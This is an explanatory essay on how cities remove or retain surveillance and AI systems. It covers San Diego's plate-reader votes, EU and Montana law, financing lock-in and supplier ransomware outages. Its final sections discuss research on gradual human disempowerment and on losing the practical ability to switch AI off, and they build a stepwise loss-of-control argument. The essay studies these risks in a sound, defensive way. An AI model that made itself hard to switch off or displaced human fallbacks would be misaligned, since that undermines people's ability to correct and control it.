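In December 2025 the council reviewed 54 of the police department's policies. According to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025), it approved 52 unanimously, the streetlight cameras by 6–2 and the plate readers by 5–3, after nearly six hours of discussion in which most speakers objected. Eleven months later the council used the next yearly review to end the programme.

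In between, the politics had changed but the law barely had. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a local radio report that the campaign group reposted, reports that one council member withdrew their support in October over fears about immigration enforcement. Another did so after the domestic violence case, in which police had allegedly used the cameras for an internal investigation of an officer. The council president brought the review forward from December. The mayor, who had said in October that limiting the cameras would make life easier for criminals, promised not to veto the decision and to turn the cameras off within 24 hours.

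The yearly review gave the council a fixed occasion to act on the news, and the contract let it leave by a vote alone. The risk was visible before the scandal, because the 2023 contract lists "administrative investigation" among the permitted purposes, which arguably covers an inquiry into an officer. A careful reader could have asked about this before the council voted on the contract, as with the streetlights in 2016.

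San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board tried to review the contract in 2023. In a draft of its advice, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, the board complained that the police had not named the plate-reader supplier or produced any contract. An advisory board can make objections public, but it can't stop a council from going ahead or make a department answer them.

San José's council also reviewed its Flock cameras in March 2026. Local News Matters (2026) reports that the council kept the contract, added more limits to its rules and told staff to look at other suppliers. One member wanted to end the contract that day but doubted he had the votes.

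### What happens if nobody votes

San Diego's approved policies stay in force until the council changes them, which can decide a close case. Suppose five of the nine council members want to remove the cameras and the mayor wants to keep them. The mayor can veto the removal, and the cameras stay because an override takes six votes. If approval expired every year instead, the four members who support the cameras could not renew it, and the cameras would be removed.

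An expiry date would not have changed the result in December 2025, when the cameras had five votes. It would matter most where a council is evenly split or wants to avoid the subject. San Francisco now has the opposite default. Its police may start using a new surveillance technology, submit a policy within a year, and keep using the technology unless the city's legislators pass an ordinance against it.

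An automatic expiry is risky for AI that helps to run a service. If a council forgot to renew the software that balances water pressure, operators would legally have to stop using it, even if they weren't ready. When approval for such a system lapses, control should return to a tested fallback on a date staff know in advance. Plate readers can simply be switched off. Approval in stages, which Toronto used, works for both kinds of system. San Diego's contract includes a version of this, requiring another council vote for extra units and new functions such as gunshot detection.

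San Diego's review of older equipment has also fallen behind. The council first gave departments one year to bring existing equipment under the law, then extended the deadline to four years, until September 2026. A critic quoted by StateScoop called it "highly disappointing" that the city had not put the older equipment first. Under the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026), departments must now submit at least one older system a month. At that minimum pace, a list of 60 systems would take five years to submit.

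Reviews also cost money. Before the law passed, the San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst identified costs in staff time, consultants and legal liability, as well as the possible loss of tools that failed to win approval. A smaller city might do better to review a few systems thoroughly than to produce dozens of reports that nobody has time to read.

The law also doesn't require an impact report to cover how the city would remove the equipment or what that would cost, though the report must cover twelve other subjects, from data security to the experience of other cities. In its guide, the privacy board goes a little further and tells departments to consider what happens to the data and the technology when a contract ends. Adding removal as a thirteenth subject, with a price and a date, would take little work.

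The larger gap is that the law applies only to surveillance. A traffic program that watches the road through cameras might need approval because its images can identify people. One that does the same job with wire loops in the asphalt probably would not, although the city could depend on it just as heavily. San Diego's law does not require the council to ask whether the stored timing plans still work.

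### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can ignore or reverse its output and stop it with a button or a similar procedure. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

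The Act requires a system to halt "in a safe state" when someone stops it, but it does not require the service to continue. Flashing amber might well count as a safe state for the integrated junctions described earlier. A city that wants a junction to keep working after someone presses the stop button has to require the stored plans in its own tender.

It is also unclear how much city AI the Act covers. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect people or equipment but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. On that reading, a program that warns of dangerous water pressure is high-risk, but one that shortens queues at traffic lights may not be. The most deeply built-in AI could then fall outside the rule because the service cannot function without it.

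The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The original Act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they already use comply. By then a city may have replaced the model several times, so it makes more sense to require the override and the stop button in the next contract than to wait for the law.

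Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required providers of cloud computing and similar services to let customers move elsewhere. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. The customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, after which the provider must erase it. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch.

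This covers much of the handover and deletion in the table above for a city that rents ordinary storage or computing, but less for a city platform. The ban on switching charges does not apply to services that a provider has built mostly for one customer, as many city platforms are. Providers may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed contract early, and the right to take data away doesn't include the supplier's trained model. In 2025 an expert group gave the Commission draft standard clauses for cloud contracts, and a city could use those on switching and exit to fill some of these gaps.

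### What Montana took out

American federal guidance on retiring AI is sensible but voluntary. In its 2023 AI risk management framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to have procedures for phasing out AI safely and to decide in advance who may override or deactivate a system that isn't working as intended.

Montana nearly required something stronger. The first draft of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Operators would also have needed a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI, and would have had to review and test them every year. This was almost exactly the manual fallback a city needs.

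MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that legislators removed the whole duty by amendment. As enacted, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires the operator only to write a "reasonable" risk management policy, which it may do after it has started using the system. The policy must consider the NIST framework or a similar standard, so an operator could consider the advice on deactivation and decide not to follow it. The act sets no deadline for the policy, requires no test and names no penalty.

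The change is easy to miss because Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill, which the governor signed on 16 April 2025, under a title about "requiring shutdowns" of AI-controlled infrastructure.

The rest of the act may make rollback harder. It requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest, and its definition of government includes cities. A Montana city can presumably still cancel its own contract, since that only ends its own use. But if a developer owns the heating network in a new district and the city passes an ordinance requiring manual controls, the developer could challenge the ordinance. The draft had listed the ability to return infrastructure to human control as a compelling interest, which the city could have cited in its defense.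 The enacted list mentions only having a risk policy. The list is not exhaustive, so the city might still win, but it would have to argue in court that keeping manual controls serves a compelling interest.

Other states have taken up the idea. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which a House committee has approved, also combines limits on regulation with risk policies for AI-run infrastructure. New Hampshire's version did not become law in 2026, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

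### Which tools have removed anything?

| Tool | Has a city or state used it to remove a system? |
|---|---|
| Ending or not renewing a contract | Yes, often, for plate readers |
| Yearly review | Yes, in San Diego in November 2026, after the council had kept the same cameras in 2025 |
| Approval that lapses by a set date | It helped to end Sidewalk Toronto before construction |
| State control of the roadside | Yes, in Florida |
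| Privacy board's advice | Not by itself, since San Diego's council overruled it |
| Model clauses | No known case |
| EU AI Act's stop power | No known case |
| EU Data Act's switching rules | No known case for a city platform |
| Montana's risk policy | No, because it gives nobody a power to remove anything |

The laws and contract terms that councils have used are old and simple ones that let them stop paying, refuse to renew a contract or withdraw permission. The two European laws are too recent for their lack of cases to prove much. Almost all the known cases involve license plate readers, which are easier to remove, and none involves software that runs a city's water or traffic.

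Some shutdowns needed no vote because someone, such as Mountain View's police chief, had the authority to order them. A contract or ordinance can name such a person in advance. In an emergency, that may be more useful than a right to terminate, since even 30 days is a long time to leave a faulty program running.

### When someone else can overrule the city

A state can force a city to drop a system or to use one. Florida and Texas pushed local governments to drop license plate readers they might have kept. California restricts what its cities may do with the data, and its attorney general sued El Cajon in October 2025 over sharing it with federal agencies. Hangzhou's ordinance, by contrast, requires city departments to take part in the city's platform. Before signing, a city should therefore check whether a higher government could ban or require the system, and should have a way to leave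 without paying if a change in the law makes the system useless.

Residents can use the courts to correct a system that the council likes. San Diego's ordinance lets people sue the city if equipment is used on them in violation of its rules. But the city first has 30 days to fix the violation, and a winning claimant can recover at most $15,000 in lawyers' fees, which may cover only a small part of the cost of taking on a city's legal department. In September 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union's local foundation sued San Diego over its use of Flock cameras, and the council acted before the case was decided.

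A court case can also delay the last step of rollback, deleting the data, because records that might be evidence have to be kept. San Diego's contract lets Ubicquia preserve footage when the law requires it, so a promise to delete everything always has this exception. The city can at least require the supplier to list what it has kept and for which case, and to delete it when the case closes. A supplier that sues over a cancelled contract is less of an obstacle, since courts usually award money for a broken service contract rather than force the customer to keep using the service.

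Lenders rarely care whether a camera is on, but the debt can outlast the equipment. San Diego's privacy board noted in its 2023 draft that residents were still paying interest on a loan for the first streetlight system, which no longer worked. Suppose a city borrows $10 million for cameras at 4 per cent, repays it in equal yearly payments, and switches the cameras off after four years. It still owes about $7.9 million on a 15-year loan, or about $2.2 million on a five-year loan. The city owes this money even if it keeps the cameras, but a council may find it hard to tell voters that they will be paying for eleven more years for cameras that are off.

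Private investors can restrict a city more than a lender can. In 2008 Chicago leased its parking meters to investors for 75 years in return for about $1.15 billion, and it has to compensate them when it takes too many metered spaces out of use. Adding a bus lane or widening a pavement can therefore cost the city money long after it has spent the original payment. Lenders to a privately built system also commonly require the right to replace a failing operator before the city can end the contract.

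A greenfield city that pays for its platform this way could face both restrictions from its first day. It can limit them by matching the length of each loan or rental to the life of what it covers, with long loans for ducts and poles and short rentals for cameras and software. It can also fix in the contract what it would pay to leave in each year.

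## Could many cities' choices add up to something no one can reverse?

A 75-year lease constrains one city. Some researchers worry about a much larger version of the problem, in which cities, companies and governments each hand small tasks to AI until none of them can take the tasks back. Evidence from cities is relevant to the early steps of that argument, but hardly to the last ones.

### How people could lose influence gradually

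In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people could lose control to AI without the sudden takeover described in most writing about AI catastrophe. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do now partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. A government can't ignore its taxpayers, soldiers and clerks for long, and a company can't ignore its workers.

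If AI does the work, institutions need people less. Elections and shops would still exist, but officials and managers would lose less by disregarding people. Kulveit and colleagues add that the changes reinforce one another, because a company that earns more can press for rules that let it earn more still. In the end, people might have almost no influence over the institutions that shape their lives, even though nobody chose that outcome.

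City workers have some of this quieter influence. Permit clerks can strike and stop a service until somebody listens to them, and a parking officer can decline to write a fine under a new rule they think is absurd. If software issues the permits and fines, a strike has little effect and no one can decline to enforce a rule.

### A right to switch off that nobody can use

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks whether governments could still restrain the development of advanced AI if they came to think it too dangerous. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 ways governments could lose that option. One is society's dependence on AI. As AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, voters become more aware of what they would lose through restraint, even if the danger it averts is greater. He rates this dependence "difficult" to reverse,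 between developments he considers reversible and those he thinks almost impossible to undo, such as the release of a dangerous model.

Barnett's plan would ban the training of new models above a certain amount of computing but let people keep using existing ones. Hangzhou could keep running its downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 during the ban. A city's dependence on AI, for its traffic lights for example, would become a serious obstacle if dangerous models already existed, because governments would then have to control how people use AI as well. Barnett writes that, as a last resort, states might power off their AI chips altogether.

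Cities and national governments may also want opposite things. A city that runs AI on its own computers can leave a supplier more easily. Barnett wants governments to limit small buyers' purchases of AI chips and steer the chips towards large data centres, where inspectors can track them. Cities that went along with this would all depend on the same few data centres.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish the formal right to switch off a system from the practical ability to do it. An organisation can have legal authority and the key to the server room but still be unable to switch the system off because it has no workable alternative. They list six things that determine this ability: whether people can locate the process, see what it is doing, find someone with the authority to stop it, and isolate its parts; how much depends on it; and whether an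 independent fallback exists. San Diego's mayor had authority over the streetlight cameras in 2020 but had no way to isolate them.

Their paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't estimate probabilities. It also sets a high standard for calling a loss permanent. Anyone who makes that claim has to explain why no realistic way to recover remains, and pointing to a long failure to recover isn't enough.

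### From one junction to a whole society

These three works can be combined into a single argument that starts with one city's traffic lights, though none of them contains it in this form.

1. A city lets AI set its traffic lights and stops maintaining a usable fallback. This can easily happen, since stored timing plans go out of date unless engineers adjust them.
2. The people who could run the lights without AI retire or lose practice. Studies of doctors and pilots suggest that some skills do fade this way, but nobody appears to have measured it in a traffic control room.
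3. The city keeps the legal right to turn off the AI but can't use it without unacceptable disruption. San Diego was in this position with its cameras. There is no well-documented case of a city trying and failing to switch off AI that runs an essential service.
4. Other cities buy the same systems, until most of them depend on a few suppliers. Cities already share suppliers on a large scale, though the best-documented cases involve ordinary software.
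5. Governments that need fewer staff and less cooperation from the public pay less attention to what people want. The evidence from cities is thin and mostly points the other way. Hangzhou's hotline appears to have kept most of its operators after its AI assistant arrived, and many American councils gave up plate readers because residents objected.
6. Companies, the media and national governments change in the same way, and each makes the others harder to correct. Evidence about cities can't test this.
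7. People lose their last practical means of reversing the change, even if nearly everyone wants to. Nothing that has happened in any city comes close to this.

The weakest step in the argument is from shared suppliers to governments that stop listening to residents. A city that couldn't run its traffic lights without AI could still hold fair elections, and voters could choose a council that spends ten years replacing the system. Another city could keep a working stored plan for the lights at every junction while its officials ignored residents, because software had replaced the clerks and inspectors the officials used to rely on. Fallbacks protect services, but they do much less to protect residents' influence over their government.

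Local lock-in could still weaken elections by reducing what they decide. If a council has no alternative to its traffic software, a vote about traffic changes little. If the same becomes true of water, permits and policing, residents will still elect the council, but it will have little left to decide. This seems the most plausible way for a city's equipment to lead to the larger worry, and a researcher could study it by counting the council decisions that staff say they can't carry out.

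### Suppliers, models and standards in common

CodeRED, an American service that sends emergency alerts by phone, text and email, shows how many cities can share one supplier. *Cambridge Public Safety Agencies Issue CodeRed Emergency Notification System Update* (2025), a notice from the City of Cambridge, reports that thousands of local agencies used it. They sent warnings about snow emergencies, evacuations and large water outages. In November 2025 a criminal group, INC Ransom, attacked the supplier. Its customers lost access on 10 November, according to *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025), a notice from Beltrami County, Minnesota.

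The damage then reached a separate system, the federal alert network. The City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025) reports that the network was disconnecting agencies that used CodeRED to send messages through it. Beltrami County had to rely partly on its website and on Facebook pages, which mainly reach people who are already looking for news.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two mechanisms that both appear in this case. In a common-mode failure, one weakness affects many users at once, as when every CodeRED customer lost the service. In propagation, one service fails and disrupts another, as when those customers also lost their route into the federal network.

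Sweden had a similar failure that August, after an attack on Miljödata, which supplies personnel systems to about 80 per cent of the country's municipal governments. ITPro's *Ransomware attack on IT supplier disrupts hundreds of Swedish municipalities* reports that the attack severely disrupted about 200 municipal and regional governments. The Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, a Miljödata customer, restarted its system for managing staff rehabilitation cases nine days after the attack, but the attackers had obtained some of its data, according to the university's *Cyber Incident at Miljödata Leads to Personal Data Leak* (2025).

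Neither failure trapped the customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System* reports that after the CodeRED attack, some agencies tried to cancel their contracts and others moved to a rebuilt version, which relied on backups from 31 March and so lacked some residents' accounts. TechRadar's *Emergency alert systems across US disrupted following OnSolve CodeRED cyberattack* reports that the sheriff's office and emergency call board in Douglas County left the supplier over privacy. Thousands of agencies lost the service at once, but each could decide for itself what to do next. That was fairly easy because an alert service is separate from the roads, pipes and staff of the places that use it.

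Having more suppliers changes the size of each failure more than the average damage per year. Suppose 100 cities use AI traffic software, and every supplier has a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that stops the software for all its customers.

| Suppliers, with equal shares | Chance that at least one fails in a year | Cities hit by each failure | Average number of cities hit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
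| 1 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 20 | 1 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1 | 1 |

The average is the same in every row because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, expected losses add up the same way whether or not the failures are linked. But the losses can grow when failures coincide. A city whose lights go out can borrow engineers and police officers from its neighbours, unless all 100 cities have lost their lights and need their own.

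A shared AI model can also fail without an outage. If an update made the software slightly worse at detecting cyclists and 50 cities installed it in the same week, their lights would keep working, and engineers comparing results with the next city's would see nothing unusual. If the cities used different models, the worse results would stand out. Cities can reduce this risk by updating at different times and keeping the previous version. That is easier with a downloaded model like Hangzhou's than with one that a supplier runs on its own computers and can change for every customer at once.

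Standards can spread among separate owners as well. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the American railways, which had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War. The Union's victory helped to make one gauge the norm, so having many owners at the start doesn't guarantee variety later. But railways with a common gauge could still buy locomotives from different makers, just as cities with an open message format can buy traffic software from different makers. The risk of lock-in is greater when everybody adopts a format that one company controls.

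Cities also copy contracts. If a popular template leaves out the right to end the contract early, every city that signs it unchanged has the same problem, even if they buy from different firms. Copying can spread a good exit clause just as easily.

### Why so many owners may prevent a permanent lock-in

Cities buy at different times, which makes it hard for all of them to become stuck at once. If 1,000 cities have seven-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, about 143 contracts come up for renewal each year, so a rival supplier always has somebody to sell to. Cameras and controllers also wear out, so each city has to buy again and can ask for better terms.

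Cities also learn from one another's mistakes. Yeongjong decided to keep food waste out of its pipes after Songdo's newer zones had done so, and plate-reader cancellations grew quickly once the first councils had cancelled.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a broader reason to expect slow change in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the pace will be limited by how fast people and organisations can change. They also regard existing institutions as a source of stability. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier made a fuller case for slow adoption, especially where mistakes endanger people, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. If they are right, cities will have years to notice problems with AI in water and traffic systems before most cities depend on it.

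Slow institutions are also slow to deal with things that don't work, as Yeongjong's idle waste network shows. Kapoor and colleagues don't think slowness is a sufficient defence either. They want serious institutional reform and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected protection against AI's risks. For a city, resilience would include tested fallbacks.

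They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Cities may therefore hand over signal timing, where engineers can measure the queues, well before the planning of a new district. This would leave people in charge of much of what elections are about. But the public tends to stop noticing software for narrow, measurable tasks once it works.

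Jedlička challenges Kulveit and colleagues more directly, arguing that they include the feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as protest, strikes and political opposition. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. Toronto's protesters and the councils that cancelled plate readers fit his account.

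Cameras provoke unusually strong opposition, though, because people can see them and understand what they do. Few residents will protest a program that adjusts water pressure. Jedlička also acknowledges that some resistance had little lasting effect, such as that of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. One of his more successful examples is the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, in which the writers demanded rules on the use of AI. They had bargaining power because the studios needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this kind of power, so resistance probably works better before institutions stop needing the people who resist.

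Jedlička also expects dependence on AI to create groups that defend it. Employees of AI companies and of the firms that serve them would have good reason to oppose any removal, much as the utilities and engineers Hughes describes protected the electricity system. If a city gave a large AI firm cheap land for its offices, some of the city's own voters might side with the firm.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi dispute the assumption that AI could make officials unnecessary. They compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, which are ways of organising relations among people, and argue against expecting a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, governments will still need staff who can object, and AI will lead much less directly to gradual disempowerment. Farrell and Shalizi concentrate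 on language models, so their argument applies better to Hangzhou's complaints assistant than to software that controls pumps.

Having thousands of owners also has a drawback: although one city can easily leave a supplier, it is hard for many to leave together. Suppose a new supplier needs 200 customers to cover the cost of developing its software. Only 143 contracts end each year, and some of those cities will stay with the market leader because its software already works with everything else they own. The new firm may never start. Cities could get around this by agreeing to end their contracts in the same year and buying jointly, but they would then have to avoid all choosing the same replacement.

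### What would make the worry stronger or weaker?

Barnett warns that the developments he lists have no clear points of no return, so governments may recognise one only after they have passed it. A city is better placed, because it can switch off its AI for a day and see whether the service continues. National governments could collect the results of such tests to learn how many cities can still run their services without AI, which no single city can learn from its own test.

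The most useful figure would be the share of essential services with no tested fallback. Suppose a region has 100 towns whose water systems run on the same software, and enough specialists to help ten towns at a time. If the software fails and 95 towns can run their pumps without it, the specialists can help the other five at once. If only 70 can, 30 need help and 20 have to wait. The danger rises sharply once more towns lack a fallback than the specialists can help at one time.

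The number of suppliers also matters, but a simple count can mislead. Suppose one firm has 80 per cent of the market and four others have 5 per cent each. Economists often square the shares, add them up and divide 1 by the total, which here gives 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5 suppliers rather than five. The calculation should also account for shared models and data centres, since five firms that rent the same one can fail together.

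A few successful removals of AI from essential services would weaken the worry considerably. If one large city switched off its traffic AI for a month, published the delays and then changed supplier, that would be better evidence than another hundred cancelled plate-reader contracts. If a city tried this and had to give up, that would be equally strong evidence that the worry is justified.

Cities would need other figures to show whether officials still have to listen to people. They could track how many fines and refusals staff have the power to cancel, how often staff use that power, and how many complaints staff read themselves. If those numbers fell towards zero while the services ran perfectly, Kulveit and colleagues' argument would look much stronger, even in a city with a fallback at every junction.

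A national government that found too much concentration could limit any one firm's share of a service, as Britain briefly planned to do with Huawei. A 35 per cent cap like Britain's, applied to a country's traffic or water software, would require at least three suppliers. Cities would pay somewhat more, because each supplier would spread its development costs over fewer customers. The government would also still have to check that the suppliers weren't using the same model.
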